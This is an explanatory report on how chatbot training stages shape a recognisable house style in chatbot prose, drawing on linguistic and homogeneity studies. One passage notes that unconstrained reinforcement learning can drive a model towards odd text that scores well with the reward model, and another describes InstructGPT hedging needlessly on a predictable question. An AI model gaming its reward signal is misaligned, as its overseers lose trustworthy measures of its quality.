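# Why chatbot prose has a recognisable style, and whether training on expert data can change it

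## How is a chatbot trained to write?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Readers often recognise the prose, which tends to be polished, formal and evenly structured, with certain words and sentence patterns recurring. This report calls these habits of wording, sentence form, layout and tone "house style". They come from training, which runs in stages. At each stage, people or programs supply text for the model to learn from or grade what it writes. Some developers hire physicians, lawyers and published writers for this work. Whether these experts change the prose or only make the answers more accurate depends partly on what each stage can teach.

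### The base model

Training starts with a base model, which learns only to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. At every position in a document, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Training takes a great deal of text. Olmo 3, a model family that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 together with all its training data, went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the first phase alone (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

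The people who wrote this text had different purposes and skills, and a model predicts the text better if it can tell their documents apart. A clinical note that opens with a patient's age and complaint probably continues in medical shorthand, unlike a news report or an argument on a forum. A base model therefore learns many registers (varieties of language suited to particular situations), and the opening of a text determines which one the model continues in.

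A base model does not reliably answer questions, because in real documents a question is often followed by something other than an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of the time. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. When given some computer code and asked what one list in it was for, it produced four multiple-choice options, as an exam paper would. Both are reasonable continuations of a document. GPT-3 was often able to answer, though. It answered the code question about half the time, and it followed instructions better when the prompt began with a few worked examples.

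### Learning from example answers

Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The basic recipe comes from the same paper by Ouyang and colleagues, whose InstructGPT models were forerunners of ChatGPT. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token training on a far smaller set of documents, each consisting of a prompt and a good answer. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts. Most of the answers were short. The average length was 38 tokens for prompts the contractors wrote themselves and 88 for prompts from OpenAI's customers.

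This kind of imitation copies everything in the example. Training makes each token of the answer more probable, whether it belongs to a fact, a greeting or a bullet point, so the model learns the writer's incidental habits along with what makes the answer good. Stock phrases can spread this way. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, describes models that began their answers with "As an AI language model...". The developers linked the habit to machine-written training examples that mentioned a cut-off date, and removed those examples.

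### Learning from comparisons

Writing good answers is slow, and most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better. Preference learning uses these judgements. The InstructGPT contractors ranked 4 to 9 answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. OpenAI then trained a reward model on the pairs. A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the reward.

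A simple formula, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, connects rewards with choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are their rewards, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of being picked. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between rewards.

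Reward models match raters' preferences only loosely, because raters disagree with one another. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time, and its reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose ratings they were trained on about 72% of the time.

Reinforcement learning then puts the rewards to use. The assistant in training writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left to run freely, this can drive the assistant towards odd text that happens to score well, because a reward model is accurate only on answers like the ones it learned from. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant's probabilities move away from those of the starting model, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give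 the best possible solution to this trade-off:

p_new(A) ∝ p_old(A) × exp(r(A) / β)

In this formula, p_old(A) is the probability that the starting model writes answer A to a given prompt, p_new(A) is the probability after training, and r(A) is the reward. The function exp(z) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Beta (β) is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula gives each possible answer a weight, and rescaling the weights to add up to 1 turns them into probabilities.

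A small beta lets small differences in reward have large effects on style. Suppose two answers are equally probable at the start, and one has a reward 0.1 higher than the other. With a beta of 1, the higher-reward answer becomes 1.1 times as probable as the other. With a beta of 0.1 it becomes 2.7 times as probable, and with 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, about 148 times. A slight average preference for tidy lists could in this way become close to a fixed habit. However, the formula describes the end point of perfect training, and real runs stop short of it. It also multiplies the old probability, so a style that the starting model almost never produces stays rare unless its reward is very high.

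Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to avoid needing a separate reward model. They rearranged it to express an answer's reward in terms of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, then put that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. The rescaling term cancels because it is the same for both answers. The resulting rule trains the model directly on pairs of answers. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and makes the largest adjustments for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. This method, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), is now common in open models.

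People rated models' answers much more highly after preference learning. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the GPT-3 base model with 175 billion.

### Learning from checkers and judges

For some tasks, a program can grade the answer without a rater. In the last stage of Olmo 3's training, the model writes several answers to each prompt, each answer is scored, and training makes the ones with above-average scores more likely. A maths answer scores 1 if it matches the reference solution and 0 otherwise. Code has to pass tests, and if a prompt sets explicit constraints, a set of functions checks that the answer meets them all. The maths checker doesn't assess the prose, so a terse solution and a florid one with the same result earn the same reward.

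Open-ended conversation has no such test, so a language model, called a judge, stands in for a rater and scores each answer between 0 and 1. Some developers also give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria, and base the reward on how many the answer meets. With a judge, wording and layout can affect the score again. Ettinger and colleagues noticed that training only on explicit constraints lowered the model's results on a test of general chat, and that mixing in other tasks, including judged chat prompts, prevented the drop.

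### Who supplies the data

Developers pay annotators to write, edit or judge text for training. Annotators who compare or score answers are called raters. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 general annotators through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. OpenAI chose annotators mainly for how they handled sensitive material and how closely their rankings matched its researchers' own, and generally told them to skip evaluations that required expertise they lacked. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the models learned the preferences of these annotators and of the researchers who wrote the annotators' instructions.

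Subject-matter experts are annotators, such as physicians, lawyers or published writers, hired for their professional knowledge. They may write answers, edit a model's drafts or grade them, and this work is used at different stages of training. An expert's own answer can serve as an example for supervised fine-tuning, while a grade only indicates which answers to favour, so the wording still comes from the model.

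When current open models are trained, other models do most of this work. The table compares InstructGPT with Olmo 3 Instruct, the conversational version of Olmo 3.

| Stage | InstructGPT (2022) | Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Contractors, about 13,000 prompts | Mostly other models, about 2.2 million prompts |
| Comparisons | Contractors' rankings, about 33,000 prompts | Pairs built or judged by models, about 260,000 prompts |
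| Reinforcement learning | Reward model trained on the contractors' rankings, about 31,000 prompts | Checkers and an automatic judge, about 172,000 prompts |
| Penalty for leaving the starting model during reinforcement learning | Yes, with a beta of 0.02 | None |

Many of Olmo 3's prompts come from real users, but most of the answers are synthetic data, meaning text written by a model. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote new answers to replace those from older GPT models. For 125,000 of the comparisons, nobody judged the answers. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the developers had a large model, Qwen3-32B, write the preferred answer and a very small one from the same family, Qwen3-0.6B, write the rejected one. GPT-4.1 graded a further set of answers from a pool of 23 models. Human experts had only a minor role, such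 as writing college-level exam questions and reference answers used in the reinforcement learning. That material can teach a model to give correct answers, but it contains little professional prose to imitate.

In preference learning, a model learns from the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one, and it can learn any consistent difference, including one of style. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning version of Olmo 3 on a large model's answers alone, its average test score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used the same kind of answers as the preferred half of each pair, with a small model's answers as the rejected half, the score rose to 72.9.

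Olmo 3 departs from the 2022 recipe in two more ways that make it harder to trace a habit to its source. Its base model was trained on instructions and worked reasoning late in its own training, so it no longer reflects only human documents. Its reinforcement learning has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the formula with beta describes the DPO stage but not this final stage.

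The order of the training stages also varies between developers. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages of Apertus 1.5, a Swiss open model, as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage, while one experimental line of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The training data also matter. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that similar stages narrowed the range of a model's answers to different degrees in model lines that used different data.

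### Style and content

An answer's content is the facts, reasoning and advice it gives. Its style is how it presents them, through word choice, sentence form, order, layout and tone. A training method may improve either one without changing the other. For example, a medical answer can be correct but read nothing like a doctor's letter, or it can read just like one and recommend the wrong dose.

In practice, layout and content change together. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert asks two versions of one model what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. The first version has had only supervised fine-tuning, and the second has had DPO as well. The first answers in four paragraphs of plain prose. The second begins with prose, then switches to numbered points with bold labels, a bulleted list of applications and a numbered list of challenges. Lambert fairly describes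 the information as similar, but the longer second answer also mentions inverse reinforcement learning, which the first does not. A rater who preferred the second answer might have liked the layout or the extra material, and the recorded choice would be the same.

The reward model has the same problem because it gives the whole answer a single score. Accuracy and formatting both contribute to that score, and if accurate answers in the data also tend to be long, length will be rewarded too. Ettinger and colleagues found this problem in their own pairs. Larger models write longer answers as well as better ones, so a model trained on the contrast learns to be wordy. They therefore kept only chat pairs whose two answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. That controls for length, but differences in tone or sentence rhythm are much harder to filter out.

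Wording can also change what an answer claims. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty. The raters may then have favoured answers that hedged, which the reward model learned to score highly.

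## What marks chatbot prose, and do all chatbots share it?

Linguists who compare chatbot prose with similar human writing find that chatbots use more nouns and adjectives, fewer pronouns and less varied phrasing. Most chatbots share these tendencies, but each model also has its own habits, which show most clearly in its vocabulary, its layout and the way it opens and closes an answer.

### A sample passage

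The text below is an invented reply to someone who asks how to keep a sourdough starter alive. It contains, close together, habits that a real answer would spread over a page.

> Great question!
>
> **Caring for your starter**
>
> Regular feeding is one of the most important factors in the preservation and development of a starter, supporting an intricate community of wild yeasts and ensuring consistent fermentation.
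>
> - **Feeding:** Replace half of the starter with fresh flour and water every day.
> - **Storage:** Refrigeration slows fermentation, reducing the need for maintenance.
>
> Let me know if you'd like a feeding schedule!

| Group | In the passage | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "intricate" | A literary word that some models use far more than people do |
| Words | "one of the most" | A stock phrase |
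| Grammar | "preservation", "development", "fermentation", "refrigeration", "maintenance" | Nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives |
| Grammar | "supporting...", "ensuring...", "reducing..." | Present participial clauses, which are "-ing" phrases hung on a sentence |
| Grammar | "preservation and development" | Phrasal coordination, in which "and" joins phrases rather than whole clauses |
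| Layout | The heading, the bullet points and the bold labels | Formatting that breaks up a short answer |
| Openings and closings | "Great question!", "Let me know..." | Stock remarks with no information in them |

A baker might give the same advice in two sentences: "Throw away half of it every day and top it up with flour and water. In the fridge it needs feeding less often."

### Counting words and grammar

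The most detailed counts come from a Carnegie Mellon University team's study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Lead author Alex Reinhart, quoted in Johndrow's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, says that people adapt how they write and speak to the situation, and the team tested whether models do the same.

The researchers gathered 12,000 English texts of six kinds: academic articles, news, fiction, podcast transcripts, blogs, and television and film scripts. From each they took two consecutive passages of about 500 words. They gave the first passage to a model and compared its continuation with the human author's second passage. They tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and two sizes of Meta's open model Llama 3, each as a base model and as an assistant. They also told the assistants to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction.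 They discarded every text on which any model had failed, which left 8,290. Because the person and the model continued the same text, a difference in topic or genre can't easily explain a difference in style.

A program then counted 66 features in each passage, taken from the linguist Douglas Biber's list for describing registers. The assistants used present participial clauses at 2 to 5 times the human rate. In one GPT-4o sentence, for example, a wrestler dances around the ring "leaning on his agility" and "evading" blows. The assistants also used nominalisations at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate and favoured phrasal coordination. These features pack a lot of information into noun phrases, as an academic article does. But GPT-4o used passives that leave out who did the action, such as "the model was fitted", about half as often as people did, although they are common in academic writing.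 The Llama base models stayed much closer to human rates.

Grammatical habits are better evidence of chatbot style than vocabulary because they appear in almost every paragraph. The differences in vocabulary look larger, but they involve words that are rare in human writing. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini used "camaraderie", "palpable", "tapestry" and "intricate" at more than 100 times the human rate. If people use a word once in a million words and a model uses it 100 times as often, it still appears only once in 10,000 words, so most short answers won't contain it. A single text can also distort the count of a rare word. The smaller Llama base model used the name "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because it repeated the name 308 times in one text.

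The 66 counts alone are also enough to identify the writer fairly well. The team trained a classifier on them to assign unseen passages to one of seven sources, the six models or a person, and it was right 66% of the time, against 14% for random guessing. It mistook only 4.2% of the models' passages for human writing and 9.8% of the human passages for a model's. In most of its mistakes, it confused the two sizes of the same model.

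Comparisons on other kinds of text mostly agree. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found half as many pronouns in essays written with language models as in people's own essays, with 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. As pronouns fell, so did first-person arguments from experience. Even when models were only supposed to edit lightly, pronouns fell by 31–56% and adjectives rose by 40–87%, while human revisers typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5%. A writer who asks a chatbot to tidy a draft may therefore get back a more impersonal one.

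Model prose is also more uniform than human prose. In *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, an early comparison of six models, more of the models' sentences were between 10 and 30 tokens long, while human journalists wrote more long sentences. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that people use a wider range of words and phrases than models do. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in its larger collection of model text and 870 times in the human one.

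The difference is much smaller in scientific prose. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) describes text modified by a language model as denser and more complex in syntax, with more negations and adverbial clauses and fewer conjunctions and dates. Yet when given a random pair of texts, one modified and one not, a statistical model using such features could pick out the modified one only about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is probably because scientific prose is already dense and impersonal, so chatbots have less to change.

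### Where chatbots sit among human registers

Biber's method, multidimensional analysis, groups features that tend to occur together, because readers can't see what a text is like from a list of 66 separate rates. Texts with many second-person pronouns, for instance, also tend to have short words and present-tense verbs. A statistical procedure finds these groups in a large collection of texts, and linguists interpret each one as a dimension of register. A text can then be placed on a scale such as chatty to informational.

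Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, applied the method to 16 models in various settings. They too had models continue human texts, this time from the first 500 words, and compared the result with the real second half. The English texts came from BE21, a collection of contemporary British writing. For each dimension they calculated a score:

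score = average(human second half − model's continuation) / standard error(human second half − human first half)

The standard error here is the margin of uncertainty in the average difference between the two human halves. The researchers needed it because human texts also drift. In English, their second halves were on average more informational than their first. To get one figure per model, the researchers squared the scores, added them up and took the square root. A large figure shows a shift that chance can't explain, but readers might not notice it.

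Most models shifted English texts in the same directions:

| Dimension | Typical shift |
|---|---|
| Involved or informational | Towards informational, away from the personal and interactive |
| Narrative or non-narrative | Small |
| Reference that depends on the situation, or explicit reference | Towards explicit, often strongly |
| Abstract or non-abstract information | Towards non-abstract |
| Elaborated on the spot, or integrated | Small |

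These results fit the Carnegie Mellon counts. In Biber's scheme, nominalisations and phrasal coordination are at the explicit end of the third row. Words such as "here" and "yesterday", which make sense only if the reader knows the situation, are at the other end. Passives are at the abstract end of the fourth row, and GPT-4o uses few of them.

The closest match to human English came from a base model, the largest version of Llama 3.1. Its overall shift from human writing was about as large as the shift between two halves of a human text. OpenAI's davinci-002, an old base model, did especially well on explicit reference, where most other models failed. The assistants varied. Milička and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's chat version differed greatly from its text-completion version on the first two dimensions in fiction, but stayed roughly in place in journalism and academic writing.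 (The completion version only approximates a base model, because it had also had some preference training.) So the house style is less out of place in a news report than in a story or memoir. One of the human texts was a memoir about learning what hope means, in plain, conversational English. Llama's base model continued it in the same voice. GPT-4.5 wrote of hope, "It's not apologetic; instead, it is brave, grounding, life-giving", which combines a string of adjectives with the "not X but Y" pattern.

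A chatbot's default style depends on its instructions as well as its training. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long set of hidden instructions that ChatGPT used at the time, its writing became less like what it produced under a short prompt and more like that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, had no systematic effect on style.

In Czech, the models did much worse. The best, Claude 3 Opus, scored close to 40, nearly as bad as the worst English scores. Some models shifted the texts on all eight Czech dimensions, and neither Llama 3.1 nor davinci-002 produced usable Czech. The scores probably overstate the gap between the languages, because the Czech total covers eight dimensions and the English total only six. The scores also depend on standard errors, which vary with the number of texts, so results from the two collections aren't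 strictly comparable. Even so, the failures alone suggest that models control register less well in a language that makes up little of their training data.

### One style or many?

Chatbots can share some habits of style and still sound different from one another. Linguists call one person's set of language habits an idiolect. An article in Scientific American applies the word to chatbots, and warns that a chatbot's idiolect may change when its developer updates the model. In the Carnegie Mellon counts, GPT-4o joins clauses with "and" less often than people do, while Llama 3 does so more often. GPT-4o also often uses words such as "barely" and "nearly", which Llama 3 avoids.

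Such habits can persist when a model is told to write like somebody else. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews imitating particular human reviewers. Each model's reviews formed a separate cluster on a map that places similar texts close together.

Idiolect seems to vary by model rather than by developer. Milička and colleagues grouped models by their scores, and models from the same company were usually in different groups. The Carnegie Mellon classifier, however, often confused two sizes of the same model, which had been trained on similar data.

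### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that chatbots are growing alike. They put 100 open-ended questions from real users to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each question from each model. They then converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what a text is about, and measured how similar the embeddings were. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, and unrelated texts score close to 0.

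When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Some shared whole phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our", which DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote when asked to describe a range of phone cases. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

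*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these similarities lack a proper baseline. Jiang's team compared them with pairs of answers to different questions, which score about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same question will score higher than that, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. A fairer baseline is pairs of answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang's original same-question pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but much less than the first comparison implied.

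The metaphors about time also turned out to be less neatly divided. One version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes "just two primary clusters", while another more cautiously describes two visible regions in a plot. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparisons in 2,150 answers that Jiang's team had collected from 43 models. The river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%, behind thieves at 4.5%. These figures make the answers look more alike than two clusters would suggest. This doesn't show that the river is a symptom of collapse, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has yet measured how often people would choose it today. Schaeffer's team ran a small pilot with paid volunteers but abandoned the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

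In the Hivemind results, the embeddings of two answers to different questions had a similarity of 0.111 when the answers came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models. If embeddings registered a model's house style, answers from the same model should have been noticeably more similar. The results are therefore evidence about the content of models' answers, but little evidence about their style.

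### Separating meaning from form

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single similarity score with 25 measures. Some compare meaning, either across whole answers or sentence by sentence. Others cover vocabulary, grammar, emotion, punctuation, length, lists, headers, bold type, and stock openings and closings.

The researchers first checked what readers notice. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers on a five-point scale, with three ratings per pair. They rated overall similarity on the first day, and meaning and form separately on the next. Meaning mattered most, with a correlation of 0.71 with overall similarity when form was held constant, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is no relation. The correlation for form was 0.33 when meaning was held constant. Embedding similarity correlated moderately with the ratings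 of meaning, at 0.42, and hardly at all with those of form, at 0.14. The best predictor of perceived similarity in form was whether both answers used lists, at 0.59. The sample is small, and the researchers had edited some answers to add variety in form, but the raters agreed with one another more about form than about meaning.

The main comparison covered 18 models, with at least 30 answers from each to 279 open-ended questions. The researchers had removed any request for a particular style or format from the questions. For each measure they worked out the average distance between two answers to the same question from the same model (D_same), the distance between answers to the same question from different models (D_different), and the distance between random pairs from the whole collection (D_random). They then combined the three:

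N = (D_random − D_different) / (D_random − D_same)

N is 1 if another model's answer is as close as a second answer from the same model, and 0 if it is no closer than a random answer to a random question.

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pair | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the whole answer (embedding) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 |
| Mix of word classes | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.72 |
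| Lists, used or not | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.70 |
| Range of vocabulary | 21.6 | 38.2 | 46.5 | 0.33 |
| Headers, used or not | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.24 |
| Stock opening, used or not | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.12 |
| Stock closing, used or not | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.10 |

Answers from different models were close in meaning, and fairly close in grammar and emotional tone. They differed most in vocabulary, headers, openings and closings. For the measures marked "used or not", the distance is the share of pairs in which only one answer uses the feature. Only one answer used a header in 8% of pairs from the same model and 40% of pairs from different models.

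N is low for openings and closings, but it would be low even if models disagreed only occasionally. Whether an answer begins with "Great question!" depends more on the model than on the question. Random pairs nearly always come from two different models, so on this kind of measure they look much like the pairs in the "different models" column, which pushes N towards 0. About 70% of pairs of answers from different models agreed on whether to use a stock closing. The habit is still distinctive because each model is consistent, with pairs of its own answers agreeing 90% of the time.

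Openings, closings and vocabulary best separate the models, but they were only weakly related to readers' ratings of form, for which lists and length mattered more. However, the raters saw only isolated pairs, and someone who reads the same chatbot every day has more chance to notice that it always signs off the same way.

### Newer models

Qiu and colleagues also followed five families of open models, including Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the Olmo series, using one release a year from 2024 to 2026. The models became more repetitive. The distance between a model's own answers changed significantly on 22 measures and shrank on 17 of them. The distance between different models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14.

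Layout was the main exception. The gap between models shrank by 40% in whether they used lists and by 22% in how often they started a new paragraph, but it grew by 78% in range of vocabulary, 85% in stock openings and 169% in stock closings. The results for meaning were mixed. Embeddings alone would suggest that the models were converging, because whole answers moved 10% closer by that measure, but a sentence-by-sentence comparison showed them moving almost 10% further apart.

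The tally of 14 out of 21 is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the measures overlap. For example, two of them count lists, and three depend on matching words or sentences. Model size and design also changed from year to year, so the trend can't be attributed to training alone. The five families consist of fairly small models, and the three commercial systems in the 18-model comparison were lightweight versions, so the largest chatbots may behave differently.

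To see where the differences arise, the researchers compared Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 at successive stages of training. Many differences in layout, openings and closings became pronounced at supervised fine-tuning. Preference learning then brought the two models closer in meaning, with the distance between their embeddings falling from 0.252 to 0.172 with DPO and to 0.164 after the final reinforcement learning. They also became more similar in how densely they used lists, but grew further apart in their use of headers, openings and closings. The gap in range of vocabulary widened with DPO and then narrowed. So the later stages don't make models more alike in every aspect of style. However, this comparison covers only one pair of models, both trained by the Allen Institute for AI, and other developers' methods could give a different pattern. The base models are also only a rough reference point,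 because they needed worked examples in the prompt before they would answer properly.

### The human baseline is moving

All the comparisons with human writing depend on when people wrote the human texts. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues, who analysed more than 880,000 texts. They found that language models are making people's writing styles more alike while leaving the meaning largely intact. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), their own version of the paper, reports that texts posted online varied less in linguistic complexity after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Variety dropped sharply at first and kept falling as more people used language models. That part of the study is observational, but the range of styles also narrowed when the researchers had models polish or rephrase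 human texts.

Some of this shift must come from people who post a chatbot's words as their own, but that can't easily explain a change in unscripted speech. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found such a change in 737,083 hours of podcast conversation. Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. The researchers estimated how common the words would have been without ChatGPT and attributed the rise to it. In a separate experiment with 496 people, a short conversation with a chatbot led participants to pick up its words.

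A comparison with recent human text could therefore make a chatbot look more human than it would have looked in 2021, even if its prose hadn't changed. The English texts that Milička and colleagues used avoid this problem because they date from around 2021. The fiction in the Carnegie Mellon collection came from books that are out of copyright, so some of its difference from chatbot prose may be a difference between older and modern English. The Carnegie Mellon team also built a second collection from contemporary American texts, where this is less of a problem.

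## At which stage of training does the style appear?

Much of the style appears during post-training, when a developer turns a base model into an assistant. In several open models, supervised fine-tuning seems to bring the largest change, but this depends on the training data, and later stages also affect the style. The evidence that post-training matters is much stronger than the evidence about what each stage contributes.

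### The same openings before and after post-training

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) make the clearest comparison in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They took openings of 75 to 100 tokens from human texts in five genres: student essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and opinion pieces. Nearly all the texts predate ChatGPT. For each opening, they compared three continuations: the human author's own, one from a base model, and one from the post-trained version of that model. They kept a model's continuation only if its length was within 20% of the human one's. The models included Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral, Olmo 3 and several sizes of Qwen 2.5.

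The researchers then ran AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Pangram, the most accurate, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts and 9.2% of the base models' texts. GPTZero, the next most accurate, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Both sets of texts came from machines, so the detectors were mostly picking up something that post-training had added. The researchers had filtered out gibberish from the base models, so it can't explain the gap. Only one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, didn't show the pattern, and it also wrongly flagged human text more often than the others.

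A low detection rate doesn't make base-model text human-like. Commercial detectors exist mainly to catch chatbots, and they may miss machine text that doesn't sound like one. The researchers therefore added a measure that needs no detector. They assembled about 600 billion tokens of mostly pre-2023 text, and for each word of a continuation they found the longest run of words starting there that appears verbatim in this collection. The average length of these runs is the overlap density:

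overlap density = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N) / N

Here N is the number of words in the continuation, and ℓ₁ is the length of the run that starts at the first word. Suppose the text is "the cat sat quietly", and the collection contains "the cat sat" and "sat quietly" but not "cat sat quietly". The runs are then 3, 2, 2 and 1 words long, and the density is 2.

| Genre | Human author | Base model | Post-trained model |
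|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 |
| Short stories | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 |
| Student essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 |
| News articles | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 |

In every genre, the post-trained models reused fewer of the word sequences that people have already written. That could be a sign of originality, so the measure shows only distance from existing human wording. The figures in the human column are probably too high, because the collection includes the essay website and the Reddit posts that supplied some of the human texts, so those texts could match copies of themselves. The comparison between base and post-trained models is fairer, although a base model might gain some overlap by reciting a text it had memorised.

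The base and post-trained models also received different prompts. Base models received the raw opening to continue, while post-trained models received a chat request, such as one for a news article on a given subject, with an instruction to begin with the opening words. To measure the effect of this difference, Anand and colleagues gave three pairs of models identical raw-text prompts. Pangram-style detection was still higher after post-training, by 89.9 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B, 50.7 for Llama 3.1 8B and 30.8 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The average gap in the main experiment was about 89 points, so the chat format may account for a good part of the effect in Llama and most of it in Qwen. This control is imperfect because post-trained models write noticeably worse when continuing raw text.

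In many of the models, part of the style corresponds to a single direction in the internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it writes. But in Olmo 3 and the final version of Tülu 3, this direction captures very little of the style. Removing the direction also makes the text somewhat less fluent and less relevant to the prompt.

Anand and colleagues tracked this component through the training stages of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. They concluded that supervised fine-tuning generally contributes most, and that later stages add effects in some genres, especially news and scientific abstracts. Their figures support this better for Tülu 3 than for Olmo 3. After Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning, the component accounted for 12 to 59 percentage points of Pangram's detection rate, depending on the genre. After the later stages, it accounted for very little outside news. After Olmo 3's supervised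 fine-tuning, the component made no positive contribution in four of the five genres. Its largest effect in Olmo 3 was 22 points, in scientific abstracts after DPO.

These figures cover only the part of the style that one direction can capture. Pangram still flagged 99% of the final Tülu 3 model's texts, so the style had not faded. The later effects are probably small because the style had become harder to isolate. Measuring the text itself after each stage is a better way to tell how much each stage contributed.

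### How variety falls from stage to stage

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) made such a measurement on OLMo 2 7B in *I've Seen How This Goes*, but of the variety of its answers rather than their style. They had a separate base model read ten answers to the same prompt, one after another. If the answers share patterns, the base model picks them up from the earlier answers and predicts the last one more accurately. The score is how unpredictable the last answer still is, multiplied by a measure of how plausible the answers are individually, so that random words don't count as variety.

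| Stage | General prompts | Prompts from a novelty benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| Final reinforcement learning | 0.281 | 0.303 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about three-quarters of the total fall on the general prompts and for over 60% on the others. The reader model can detect any kind of repetition, including stock openings and repeated ideas, and the score combines them all. Openings have a large effect on the score because the answers were at most 100 tokens long.

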